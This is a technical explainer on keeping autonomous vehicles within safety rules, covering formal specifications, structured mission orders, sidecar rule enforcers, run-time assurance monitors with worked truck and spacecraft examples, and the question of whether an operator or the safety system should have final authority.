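The crossing rule allows the boat to go from outside to inside only if it has permission. The leaving rule requires a boat that loses its permission to be out within five minutes. This time limit must be based on the hazard, for instance on how quickly the next tanker could arrive. The crossing rule also requires the monitor to predict a crossing, because reacting after the boat has crossed would be too late. The monitor can use the 45-metre braking distance to make this prediction.

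Nelson and colleagues use signal temporal logic, a version of the notation that handles continuous measurements and time limits. One of their rules is that a request the software has interpreted with low confidence must never start a manoeuvre. A simple way to write it is

$$\Box((\text{ready} \land \text{confidence} < C_{\min}) \rightarrow \bigcirc\,\neg\text{manoeuvring})$$

If the drone is waiting for a request and the confidence score for its latest audio or visual input is below the threshold $C_{\min}$, the drone must not be manoeuvring at the next step. For example, if the threshold is 0.8 and the speech software recognises "go forward" with a confidence of 0.6, the command has no effect.

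Designers should probably exempt "stop" from this rule, because a drone that ignores a mumbled "stop" may hit somebody, which is worse than losing a few seconds by ignoring a mumbled "go forward".

Few operators or managers can read these formulas, so Nelson and colleagues also wrote 11 requirements in fixed English sentence patterns. For example, when a hard safety limit is violated or a violation is predicted, the run-time monitor shall abort the manoeuvre and put the drone into an emergency hold. They also wrote a three-part contract for "go forward". Preconditions, such as adequate confidence and fresh data, must be true before the movement starts. Invariants, such as clearance from the ground, must stay true during it. Postconditions describe an acceptable end, either an approved position or a safe hover.

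The team built a prototype by hand from the requirements and tested it in a laboratory with a simple simulated drone. When they placed obstacles in the drone's way, the software stopped or shortened its movements. They did not measure how often the software would fail, and the model does not yet account for wind, drift in satellite positioning or communication delays. Engineers could use the formal notation to generate a controller automatically or prove properties of it, but the team had not yet done either.

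### Mission orders with defined outcomes

Commanders usually think in tasks, such as going to the waiting point, asking for permission, surveying the berth and coming home. A structured mission order also lists tasks, but it fixes in advance the possible outcomes of each task and what the vehicle does after each outcome.

Donald Brutzman, Curtis Blais, Duane Davis and Robert McGhee of the Naval Postgraduate School built their version on the Rational Behavior Model, a three-layer software architecture patterned on how crews operate submarines. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) recount the model's history in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a report funded by the defence company Raytheon. In the mid-1990s the model ran at sea on Phoenix, an underwater vehicle about 1.8 metres long. The top layer played the commander's role and reasoned in predicate logic, a general logic of facts and rules.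 Phoenix worked well, but the researchers concluded that nobody can, in general, prove such reasoning correct for a given mission.

For its successor, Aries, they switched to finite-state logic, in which a mission is always in one of a fixed list of states. They could then check every possible outcome and confirm that each mission did what they intended.

At first, a task could end only in success or failure. In the early 2010s the researchers decided that more powerful vehicles needed ethical limits, and they added a third outcome. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) calls it "constraint", and the 2020 report calls it "exception". It applies when the vehicle cannot ethically complete the task, when time runs out, or when the vehicle cannot determine whether the task succeeded or failed.

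An order for the survey boat might look like this:

| Task | After success | After failure | After exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sail to a waiting point outside the zone | Task 2 | Task 5 | Task 5 |
| 2. Ask the harbour master for permission | Task 3 | Refused: task 4 | No clear answer in 10 minutes: task 5 |
| 3. Survey the berth inside the zone | Task 5 | Task 5 | Permission withdrawn: task 5 |
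| 4. Survey the breakwater outside the zone | Task 5 | Task 5 | Task 5 |
| 5. Return to base | Mission complete | Mission aborted | Mission aborted |

This order has 27 possible sequences of outcomes, so a person could check them all in a few minutes. Nine include the survey inside the zone, and in all nine the boat has already received permission. If the boat could ask again after an unclear answer, the number of sequences would be unlimited. Repeated tasks therefore need a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of attempts, a deadline or a minimum battery charge.

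The table alone does not keep the boat out of the zone, because the boat could cut through on its way home. Engineers deal with this by attaching constraints to individual tasks. Brutzman and colleagues mention no-fly zones, time limits and permissions that the vehicle must obtain first. Tasks 1, 2 and 4 could carry the constraint "stay outside the zone". Task 5 needs different wording, since the boat may be inside the zone when it starts for home.

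### Checking the order before launch

The Naval Postgraduate School team writes its orders in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a text format with labelled fields. People can read it, and software can convert it into the command languages of different vehicles. A program first checks the form of the order, such as whether every label exists and every number is within its permitted range, so it would reject a misspelt task or a negative depth.

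The next check uses the Mission Execution Ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, and the permitted relationships between them. Reasoning software uses it to look for contradictions and missing prerequisites. One rule is that a mission must start with exactly one goal. Finally, an officer reads the order and should be able to say that a human crew could carry it out as written. If the officer cannot, the order probably needs rewriting whether or not a robot is involved.

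The ontology in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) cannot express every rule its designers wanted. The paper lists two that are beyond description logic, the restricted logic behind the ontology: a vehicle may perform a mission only if it can identify all the mission's constraints, and it must be capable of accomplishing all the goals. These rules matter for safety because, without them, a boat that cannot receive the harbour master's digital permission could pass the remaining checks with an order it is unable to follow. An ordinary program could compare the constraints with a list of the boat's abilities, but only if somebody had tested those abilities and recorded them accurately.

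### Can people supervise without constant communication?

Brutzman and colleagues claimed in 2017 that humans can ethically supervise autonomous systems "without constant communications". The 2020 report extends the claim to long distances, long periods and places where an enemy disrupts or falsifies signals. It applies the method to four naval scenarios of increasing difficulty.

In the easiest scenario, a vehicle helps recover a sailor who has fallen overboard. It launches, reaches the sailor, follows them until they are safe, and then returns. The ship is close enough for a person to order the vehicle away or take manual control, so the scenario hardly tests the claim.

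In the second, a vehicle finds and follows a lifeboat beyond the horizon, where the communications link may fail. The order specifies default behaviour and a response to low fuel. The claim is strongest here because the commander can make the important decisions beforehand and following a lifeboat is unlikely to harm anyone.

The third vehicle defends a merchant ship from pirates. It approaches, warns them and may attack, but a person must confirm who the pirates are and order any lethal force. In the fourth scenario, an enemy makes a hospital ship emit the electronic signals of a warship. A vehicle that reacts directly to the signals attacks the hospital ship, an act the report describes as a war crime. With the constraints in place, the vehicle tries to identify the ship, reports the threat and holds its fire because no human has authorised an attack.

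Without a link, the vehicles in the last two scenarios could still obey the ban on unauthorised force, but the one sent to stop the pirates could not do its job unless someone had authorised the attack in advance. The 2020 report allows a commander to store authorisations on board for critical steps, but the commander would then approve an attack without having seen the situation. The report also warns that one missing message, perhaps a human permission, could effectively mean losing control over lethal force.

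The claim is therefore convincing for prohibitions and for decisions a commander can sensibly make before launch, but weak for decisions that depend on what the vehicle detects later. In those cases, communication has to work when the decision must be made, though it need not be constant.

The evidence comes from simulation. The researchers stepped through an eight-phase version of the sailor mission interactively and left automated testing of every sequence in every mission for later. Phoenix and Aries went to sea, but without ethical constraints in their mission software.

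### A sidecar to enforce the rule

Some component has to evaluate the condition during the mission and act on the result. Fasano and Silva propose splitting the vehicle's high-level software into two containers, packages that run separately even when they share a computer. The main container holds the AI that plans and carries out the mission. The other, called a sidecar, holds the negative requirements as executable rules. It monitors the AI's decisions and blocks any that would break a rule.

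Suppose the boat's mission software plans a route that cuts across a corner of the exclusion zone. The sidecar calculates that the route crosses the boundary, checks for a valid permission and finds none. It blocks that part of the route, and the mission software has to plan another route.

Developers can retrain or replace the mission software without changing the sidecar, so engineers can test each new version against the same rules. Fasano and Silva still expect programmes to audit and update those rules separately from the mission software, as they would have to if the port moved the boundary. They also suggest giving the sidecar to a different contractor, because a company paid for mission performance has a reason to loosen the limits.

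They use "independence" to mean separate organisations, contracts or authority, and do not require a separate physical system. A single fault on the boat can therefore affect both the mission software and the sidecar. If both containers use the same satellite receiver and its position is wrong by 100 metres, the mission software can plan a route through the zone and the sidecar will approve it.

Blocking decisions also does not protect against drift. If the boat is idling 60 metres from the line and a current is pushing it towards the zone at half a metre a second, it will cross in two minutes without the mission software issuing any command that the sidecar could block. To prevent this, the sidecar would need the authority to apply power and steer. Fasano and Silva say that negative requirements can define safe states and recovery behaviour, but a component that implements these is a controller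 as well as a filter, and engineers have to verify it as a controller.

Testing a prohibition differs from testing a capability. One good run shows that the boat can survey a berth, but one run without a violation says little about whether it will always stay out of the zone. Fasano and Silva recommend testing many scenarios, including extreme conditions and deliberate faults, with simulation for those that are too dangerous to try at sea. For the harbour rule, the tests might include:

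- a permission that expired a minute ago, and one issued to a different boat;
- a position error of 50 metres;
- a link that fails between the request and the reply;
- a withdrawal of permission while the boat is inside the zone;
- a current that carries the boat towards the line with its engine off.

Each test needs an expected result, and engineers should repeat the whole set whenever the mission software changes. A failed test may mean that the sidecar has a fault or that the written rule was wrong.

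The thesis presents a conceptual framework. Fasano and Silva illustrated it with an imaginary underwater vehicle programme and did not build a sidecar or measure its performance. They acknowledge that their conclusions about efficiency and reduced risk are inferences. They leave open whether a sidecar would catch more violations than checks inside the mission software, and how often it would block a safe action.

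### Where formalisation fails

Some rules contain terms that require judgment. If the harbour master adds "except in an emergency" to a rule, engineers can define an emergency as a fire on board, a person in the water or an imminent collision. The boat will then follow the rule in every other situation, including emergencies nobody thought of.

Vague terms are common even in documents written for engineers. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers. One is that the operator have "enough information" to intervene effectively. Another is that automation increase when the user ignores "a critical amount of information". A designer can replace "enough" with a list of five displayed values, and software can check that all five are on the screen. Experiments with people are needed to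 test whether those values let an operator intervene effectively.

Other rules depend on facts that the vehicle cannot observe. A boat can measure its distance from a tanker but not the tanker captain's intentions. In the hospital ship scenario, the rule "attack only hostile ships" is clear, but the vehicle detects radio signals, not hostility. Engineers have to use a measurable substitute, and an enemy who knows the substitute can imitate it. The same difficulty arises with operators. The specialists whom Mavridou and colleagues interviewed thought that measuring a person's physical performance was feasible but that assessing their understanding or intentions was much harder.

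Missing rules are harder to find, because a checker examines only the rules it has. The survey boat could obey its rule while the sonar it tows on a 30-metre cable swings through the zone. Mavridou and colleagues found gaps of this kind across their field. Their 361 requirements included nine on monitoring human performance but none on monitoring the robot's. When they applied their categories to 448 requirements from other sources, 412 fit, and requirements on monitoring robots were among the 36 that did not. Engineers can use a list of categories to check what they have left out, but they still have to work out the missing rules themselves.

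Finally, rules can contradict one another. Logical checking can find an obvious conflict before launch, such as an order that requires both radio silence and a position report every minute. Looser conflicts are easier to miss. Nelson and colleagues forbid a low-confidence request from starting a manoeuvre, but another of their requirements lets the software "reject or constrain" such a request. A programmer who follows the second requirement could have the drone make a shorter movement, which would break the first. Rejecting every low-confidence request would satisfy both.

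Other contradictions appear only in particular circumstances. Suppose the boat must never enter the zone without permission and must never come within 50 metres of a ferry. The boat can usually obey both rules, but a ferry could turn unexpectedly and leave it no room except inside the zone. Fasano and Silva define a negative requirement as one that holds "under any conditions", so the boat would have no permitted action left. Crossing the edge of an empty zone is better than hitting a ferry full of passengers, but the software can make that choice only if somebody has ranked the two rules beforehand.

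## How does a run-time monitor keep an unverified controller within limits?

The survey boat's engineers can rank the ferry rule above the exclusion-zone rule, but software on the boat still has to enforce both during the mission. This is hardest when the primary controller, which normally chooses the boat's actions, is a learned model or a very complex program. Engineers often cannot verify such a controller, meaning show in advance that it always meets its requirements. Run-time assurance lets them use it anyway. They put a simpler, thoroughly verified component between the controller and the motors that can change or replace any command that would break a limit.

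### From Simplex to an aviation standard

The idea comes from control engineering. In 1998 Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described the Simplex architecture in a paper on how to upgrade control software safely while a system is running. A high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a simple, trustworthy one takes over if the first behaves incorrectly. Lui Sha applied the architecture to aerospace in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*, researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory were using the name "run time assurance" by 2013, and the standards body ASTM International published its first standard on the method, for drones, in 2017.

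The current edition, F3269-21, is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It calls the primary controller the "complex function" and surrounds it with four kinds of trusted component:

- an input manager, which checks incoming data before the other components use it;
- a safety monitor, which looks for misbehaviour and selects a response;
- one or more recovery functions, the standard's name for backup controllers;
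- a switch, which passes on the output of either the complex function or a recovery function.

According to Nagarajan and colleagues' account of the draft, the trusted components need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed on its own. If an autopilot failure could destroy the aircraft, the monitor has to meet the most demanding level. The method therefore shifts the work of verification to smaller and simpler components, which engineers have a better chance of verifying. Developers can then update the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, and they can use a commercial product whose source code they have never seen.

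A second rule is that, under all conditions in which the complex function may operate, there must be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the vehicle safe. For example, if engineers have tested the survey boat's emergency braking only up to 5 metres a second, the learned controller must not drive the boat any faster until they have extended the braking function to higher speeds or developed another backup.

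### A person or a program as the checkpoint

The ASTM standard allows a human to act as either the complex function or a recovery function. In one of its examples, an autopilot keeps learning in flight. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a software recovery function takes over. If that is not enough, the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the yoke.

The "deterministic checkpoints" in the US defence guide, which keep an autonomous function within set limits, can likewise be people or predictable software. "Deterministic" fits the software better, because two operators may judge the same situation differently.

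### One control cycle

A run-time monitor repeats a short sequence of steps throughout the mission. Suppose a driverless truck is heading straight for a wall, its brakes can reduce its speed by 4 metres per second every second, and its monitor runs ten times a second. One cycle might go like this:

1. The monitor reads the truck's state. The truck is 52 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres a second.
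2. It receives the requested command. The learned controller wants to accelerate at 2 m/s².
3. It predicts the result. After a tenth of a second, the truck would be 50 metres from the wall and moving at 20.2 metres a second.
4. It compares the prediction with the limits. The truck would need 51 metres to stop and would have only 50.
5. It passes, modifies or replaces the command. This command fails the test, so the monitor applies the brakes instead, and the truck stops 2 metres from the wall.

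The monitor tests the state that the command would lead to, because once the truck's actual state fails the test, braking can no longer prevent a collision. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) calls this a probe step.

The cycle does not depend on how the learned controller reached its decision, so the same monitor can check any program. The tutorial's example is the Robotarium, a laboratory that lets people upload code over the internet to drive a group of small robots. The staff could not realistically verify every uploaded program, so a filter between the programs and the robots alters commands that would cause a collision.

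### The truck and the wall

The truck's safety constraint is that it must not hit the wall. If $d$ is its distance from the wall, the constraint set contains every state in which $d$ is greater than zero, including states from which a collision is unavoidable. In the tutorial's example, a car is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It is in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall yet, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer avoid the collision.

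The boundary of the safe set follows from the stopping distance. A truck that brakes at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ takes a time $v/a$ to stop. Its average speed during that time is $v/2$, so it covers a distance of $v^2/2a$. It can stop before the wall only if this distance is no greater than $d$:

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} \le d \qquad\text{or}\qquad v^2 \le 2ad$$

At 20 metres a second with braking of 4 m/s², the truck needs 400 ÷ 8 = 50 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from the wall, it has broken no rule, but it will hit the wall at nearly 13 metres a second even with the brakes fully on. At half the speed, it would need only 12.5 metres to stop.

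Engineers can write down the constraint set from the rule alone, but the safe set also depends on the machine. Brakes twice as strong would halve the stopping distance to 25 metres, and a heavy load might lengthen it.

### Computing the safe set beforehand or simulating a backup manoeuvre

For the truck, engineers can work out the safe set in advance and store it as a formula. The monitor then only has to insert the speed and the distance. This explicit approach needs little computing power on board, but it becomes difficult as the number of variables grows. The truck has two, while a spacecraft that can move and turn in any direction has about a dozen. The available methods often cannot handle such systems, or they produce a set much smaller than the true one. The smaller set still keeps the vehicle safe, but it makes the monitor intervene when it doesn't need to.

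The implicit approach avoids computing the whole set. In each cycle, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state. It checks that every point along the simulated path satisfies the constraints and that the path ends in a backup set, a region in which the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely. The second check is needed because a ten-second simulation alone can't show whether the vehicle will stay safe afterwards. For a truck, the backup set might be all the positions in which it is standing still clear of obstacles. An aeroplane can't stop, so it might use a circle in clear air, and a spacecraft might use an orbit that stays clear of its neighbours.

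Simulation is also easier to update. If the truck picks up a load, engineers or software can change the braking figure without recomputing a large set. But small errors in the model grow as the simulated path gets longer. The simulation also checks only separate points along the path. For a truck moving at 20 metres a second, points half a second apart are 10 metres apart, which is enough to miss a narrow obstacle. Designers can combine the approaches, using a larger precomputed backup set to shorten the simulation.

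The backup manoeuvre can even come from an unverified program, such as a neural network, as long as a trusted check tests each proposed manoeuvre. If a new one fails, the vehicle follows the last one that passed.

### Replacing the command or adjusting it

Simplex monitors pass the requested command unchanged as long as it is safe and otherwise switch to the backup controller's command. The alternative is an optimising filter, which finds the safe command closest to the requested one. A common version is the active set invariance filter.

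The filter relies on a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. For the truck, the stopping-distance condition supplies one:

$$h = 2ad - v^2$$

The filter allows $h$ to fall, but only at a rate that shrinks as $h$ approaches zero. One way to write this is $\dot h \ge -\gamma h$, where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\gamma$ is a constant the designer chooses. If $u$ is the truck's acceleration, then $\dot h = -2av - 2vu$, and rearranging gives a limit on the command:

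$$u \le -a + \frac{\gamma h}{2v}$$

Suppose the truck is moving at 20 m/s, the learned controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², and $\gamma$ is 1 per second. The table compares the two methods at four distances, assuming both monitors check continuously.

| Distance to the wall | Command after switching monitor | Command after optimising filter |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | accelerate at 2 m/s² | accelerate at 2 m/s² |
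| 70 m | accelerate at 2 m/s² | hold speed |
| 60 m | accelerate at 2 m/s² | brake at 2 m/s² |
| 50 m | brake at 4 m/s² | brake at 4 m/s² |

The switching monitor intervenes later than the optimising filter and brakes as hard as it can, whereas the filter acts more gently. Designers can shift this balance by changing $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is 4 per second, the filter first changes the command at 57.5 metres.

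When there are several constraints, the filter has one inequality for each. It solves a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic programme, that minimises the squared difference between the requested and actual commands while satisfying every inequality. One calculation can therefore cover constraints that would otherwise each need a backup manoeuvre, along with a rule for choosing between the manoeuvres.

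The filter is harder to design, however, because the command must appear in the expression for $\dot h$, or the filter has nothing to adjust. Distance alone would not work as the truck's barrier function, because its rate of change is just the speed, which the truck cannot change instantly. In simulations of a vehicle approaching an obstacle, Hobbs and colleagues found that switching and filtering both kept the vehicle safe and allowed it similar freedom, though the filters were slightly more cautious. Switching can wear out actuators and jolt passengers, but a single predefined manoeuvre is easier to verify and easier for people to understand.

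### Returning control to the primary controller

After a switching monitor has intervened, it needs a rule for handing control back. An unlatched monitor does so as soon as the vehicle is safe again. On the truck, this could cause chattering, a rapid cycle in which the monitor brakes for a tenth of a second, the learned controller gets control back and accelerates, and the monitor brakes again.

A latched monitor keeps the backup controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as the truck coming to a complete stop or an operator inspecting the fault and resetting the computer. Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter aircraft out of dives, latches only until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Requiring an operator to reset the latch is riskier on a vehicle with an unreliable link, since one false alarm could leave a survey boat circling for hours.

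Designers also have to decide how much the backup controller should be able to do. A recovery controller only gets the vehicle out of danger. A reversionary controller can continue the mission, usually less efficiently, so it can keep control of the vehicle if the primary controller can no longer be trusted.

### Fourteen constraints on one spacecraft

Most vehicles have to stay within several limits at once. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS) programme studied small satellites, called deputies, that fly around another satellite, the chief, and inspect it. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) set the thrust and rotation. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a run-time assurance system that simultaneously enforces 14 constraints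 on a deputy's motion, power, temperature and relationship to other objects. For example, a deputy must avoid collisions, keep its sensors pointed away from the Sun, maintain its battery charge and hold the orientation it needs to communicate with the ground.

Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, write the motion constraints as formulas for a 12-kilogram deputy with up to 1 newton of thrust along each axis. Its centre must stay at least 10 metres from the chief's. The collision constraint has the same form as the truck's:

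$$v \le \sqrt{2a(r-10)}$$

Here $r$ is the distance between the centres in metres, $v$ is the speed towards the chief, and $a$ is the deceleration the deputy can reliably achieve, about 0.08 m/s² after allowing for its natural motion in orbit. At 1 metre a second, the deputy needs a little over 6 metres to stop.

Another constraint lowers the overall speed limit as the deputy approaches, to about 0.4 metres a second at 100 metres. A third requires the deputy's natural motion to carry it past the chief if its thrusters fail. The software checks this only for the next 500 seconds, about a twelfth of an orbit, so a deputy that passes could still drift into the chief later.

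Dunlap and colleagues left the fuel limit out of the safe set because a filter that blocked further fuel use could not fire the thrusters to prevent a collision. The STARS team enforced the limit with a switching monitor alongside the optimising filter. The team also developed a way to steer a deputy into an elliptical path around the chief, where it can remain without using fuel.

The evidence comes from simulations and laboratory tests. In the 2023 study's randomised simulations of the motion constraints, a centralised filter, which calculates commands for all the deputies together, kept them safe in every case tested, but there were failures when each deputy ran its own filter. On commercial and radiation-tolerant space processors, most versions of the filter took well under 2 milliseconds per calculation, with 100 milliseconds available at ten cycles a second. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues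 (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, tested a neural network and a filter on drones that imitated the motion of spacecraft. The STARS team reports that the system stayed on task and within its constraints despite real disturbances.

The programme also found that networks trained with the monitor on, and not penalised for its interventions, came to rely on it in risky situations. The STARS control interface lets an operator switch individual constraints off, which could leave the satellite under a controller that had never learned to stay within them. The operator can also change the constraints' values and order of priority, or send scripted commands that override the neural network. The team had not yet tested with experienced operators whether the interface helps them use these powers well.

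### Safe driving that ruins the mission

All these constraints protect the vehicle or its surroundings. A controller can satisfy them and still choose a route that makes the mission impossible. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built a monitor to catch such errors and tested it in a driving simulator.

Each simulated mission had checkpoints to visit, a destination, restricted regions and a fuel budget. The researchers inserted faults into the high-level commands. A faulty command might skip a checkpoint, cross a restricted region or waste so much of the fuel budget that the car could no longer finish. Before the car carried out a command, the monitor predicted several steps ahead to check that the car would avoid collisions and could still complete the mission. If either check failed, the monitor rejected the command, and a fallback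 controller kept the car in its lane and slowed it down.

The researchers ran each method 108 times:

| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety | 44% | 0% |
| Monitor of the current mission state | 44% | 41% |
| Look-ahead mission monitor | 73% | 59% |

The Simplex monitor detected none of the mission faults because it checked only driving safety. The current-state monitor detected 41% of them but did not improve the completion rate, since it often reacted when the mission was already difficult to save. Looking further ahead raised the completion rate from 52% with one step to 72% with four, but only to 73% with eight. The four-step version wrongly rejected 8% of acceptable commands in runs without faults.

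The mission monitor also helped when a neural network chose the commands instead of the simple rule-based planner used in the main experiment. In 36 further runs with the neural network, the monitor raised the completion rate from 28% to 75%.

In all 30 failed missions that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback controller had taken over but could not prevent the failure. The car also violated driving safety in 24 of them, and 21 involved dense traffic. Their published algorithm checks whether the requested command keeps the car within its limits for the next few steps. It does not check whether the fallback would still work afterwards, which is the central test in a monitor that simulates a backup manoeuvre. The researchers propose stronger recovery control, which would help, but so would rejecting commands that leave the car in a state from which the fallback cannot recover.

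### Where in the control stack the monitor should sit

A monitor near the bottom of the control stack, like PX4's mixer, lacks the information to enforce rules about the mission, while one near the top has it but can only influence the vehicle's movements indirectly.

Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, compare monitors that act at different levels of a spacecraft's control software. A monitor that can change only waypoints cannot directly enforce limits on torque or speed, because other software decides how the vehicle moves between waypoints. It also tends to intervene unnecessarily. A monitor with access to the low-level commands can use an optimising filter and make smaller corrections. Designers may not be able to choose freely between the two, because different companies may supply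 different layers and keep their interfaces closed.

Designers can put a monitor in each layer. In the 2022 tutorial's example of a drone, the lowest monitor keeps the aircraft stable, the next checks guidance commands, a third checks waypoints and the highest checks task assignments. But every monitor adds cost, needs testing, and brings hardware and software that can fail or be attacked. Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job or engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively.

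Another kind of monitor, a watchdog, estimates how well the neural network is likely to perform. The 2026 framework reports a test in orbit in which a neural network pointed a small satellite's sensor at a target while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. As the Sun approached the target, the network turned the sensor away, and after about 1,250 seconds the satellite no longer met its pointing requirement. When the team ran a watchdog on the flight data, the network's predicted performance started to fall at about 900 seconds. Such a warning could let a vehicle switch to another controller early. The flight is weaker evidence for run-time assurance itself, because Hobbs and colleagues left analysis of the safety monitor's performance to later work.

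### When the guarantee fails

The mathematical guarantee applies only to the vehicle in the model. Suppose the road is wet and the truck's brakes slow it at only 3 m/s², not the 4 m/s² used in the model. The monitor starts braking 50 metres from the wall, as designed, but the truck needs almost 67 metres to stop and hits the wall at 10 m/s.

Engineers can protect against this by requiring each command to be safe under every disturbance within a stated range. If the range covers braking from 3 to 5 m/s², the monitor uses the lowest value, 3 m/s², and intervenes at 67 metres, which is often earlier than necessary on a dry road. The guarantee no longer holds if braking falls below 3 m/s², as it may on ice.

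Bad sensing can cause the same kind of accident. If the distance sensor reads 10 metres too high, the truck starts braking at 40 metres and hits the wall at about 9 metres a second. A correct reading that is half a second old has the same effect at this speed. The ASTM standard's input manager is meant to catch such errors by comparing data for consistency. Other monitors check that each component sends a regular "heartbeat" signal and that values are within a plausible range, but a sensor that gives wrong but plausible readings can pass both checks.

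Some designs stop the monitor from intervening when it detects that its sensor data are unreliable, because a manoeuvre based on false data could cause a crash. A crewed aircraft still has a pilot to take over, but disabling the monitor on an unmanned vehicle could leave an unverified controller in sole control. The designer therefore also needs a backup that works without the failed sensor.

Some vehicles have no good backup manoeuvre in certain places. Stopping the engine is a reasonable backup for a truck, but the survey boat would drift, so it has to hold its position under power or leave. In the German Aerospace Center's ALAADy study, an unmanned cargo aircraft that crossed a geofence had to end its flight. This was acceptable over the unpopulated areas where it flew, but would not be over a city. A stored plan can also become useless, for example if a ferry enters the water along the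 last safe path the monitor found. Under the coverage rule, the primary controller should not operate where no backup exists, so engineers have to find these places before the mission.

Finally, there may be no command that satisfies every constraint. An optimising filter then has no solution, and a vehicle without a further backup has no safe command to carry out. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues, 2024), which enforced nine constraints on a simulated spacecraft, added slack variables so that the filter could relax chosen constraints as little as possible while the others remained strict. A designer might relax a temperature limit, for example, but not the ban on collisions.

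Systems with separate switching monitors need an order of priority. The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, which came from a NASA project, deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence, the system avoids the ground first and may cross the fence. A single monitor that handled both dangers together might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would take longer and cost more to develop.

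## Who decides when the operator and the safety system disagree?

Ranking the monitors settles conflicts between hazards, but the operator may disagree with all the monitors. When the survey drone's operator steers towards the road by hand and the geofence software blocks the command, either could be right. The operator may have confused left and right, in which case the software has prevented an accident. Or a helicopter may be coming in low over the field, with crossing the empty road the only way out of its path. The software cannot distinguish these cases, because the stick movement is the same in both and the drone has no sensor that could detect the helicopter.

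Designers have to decide before the flight whether the motors will follow the operator or the safety system when their commands conflict. They can always give priority to one of them, or make the priority depend on the hazard.

### The case for each arrangement

The best argument for letting the operator decide is that a safety system protects only against the hazards its designers listed, using the sensors and maps they gave it. A person can notice a helicopter that the system was not designed to detect, or realise that somebody entered the wrong coordinates for the geofence. The operator may also have to answer for the flight, and it is hard to hold someone responsible for a vehicle that does not follow their commands. The US defence guide gives the operator priority by forbidding a vehicle to override human control. But a drone built this way has no protection against a confused operator,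 or against an intruder who has taken over the operator's link.

The argument for letting the safety system decide is based on timing. A well-designed monitor intervenes only at the last moment, after an alert operator would already have changed course. An operator who is still steering toward the hazard at that point has probably not noticed it, and there is no time to ask them.

Whether the operator or the software should prevail depends largely on which is right more often when they disagree. Suppose that over a year of flights, operators steer towards the road 20 times by mistake and 5 times for a good reason. If wrongly blocking a command is as harmful as wrongly allowing one, the software should prevail, because it is right in 20 of the 25 disagreements. If a faulty compass then makes the software misplace the boundary and block another 40 harmless commands, the operator is right in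 45 of 65. The harms are rarely equal, though, since hitting a helicopter is far worse than flying over an empty road.

One answer is unlikely to suit every hazard. Software with an accurate terrain map can often predict a collision with a hillside better than a person watching a camera feed, while a person may be better at judging whether somebody beside the road is about to step into it. A designer could give the software final authority over avoiding terrain and the operator final authority over where to land. UN Regulation No. 157 divides authority in a similar way for cars, with its exception for steering that is about to cause a collision. But somebody has to sort the hazards beforehand, and the operator has to remember in an emergency which commands the software can override.

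### Why Auto GCAS puts collisions third

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is safety software that takes the controls from the pilot of a crewed fighter aircraft, and it has been in service for years. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed it together to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

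The software keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares it with the terrain ahead plus a safety buffer. When the predicted path touches the buffer, the software takes over. On the F-16, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It hands control back as soon as the aircraft is on course to clear the ground.

The 2022 tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues lists the system's main requirements in order of precedence:

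| Rank | Aim | Selected requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do no harm | The manoeuvre must not injure the pilot or leave the aircraft uncontrollable. The pilot can interrupt it. It must not start during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or after a failure in a supporting subsystem. |
| 2 | Do not interfere | The manoeuvre must not start during landing. The pilot can switch the system off or choose a level of protection. |
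| 3 | Prevent collisions | The manoeuvre starts when the predicted recovery path meets the terrain and its buffer. |

Hobbs and colleagues describe a failure that helps explain the first rank in this order, which looks odd for a system meant to prevent collisions. If the aircraft's navigation unit wrongly reported which way was up, the software could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore stays inactive when a subsystem it depends on has failed, even though this leaves the pilot unprotected.

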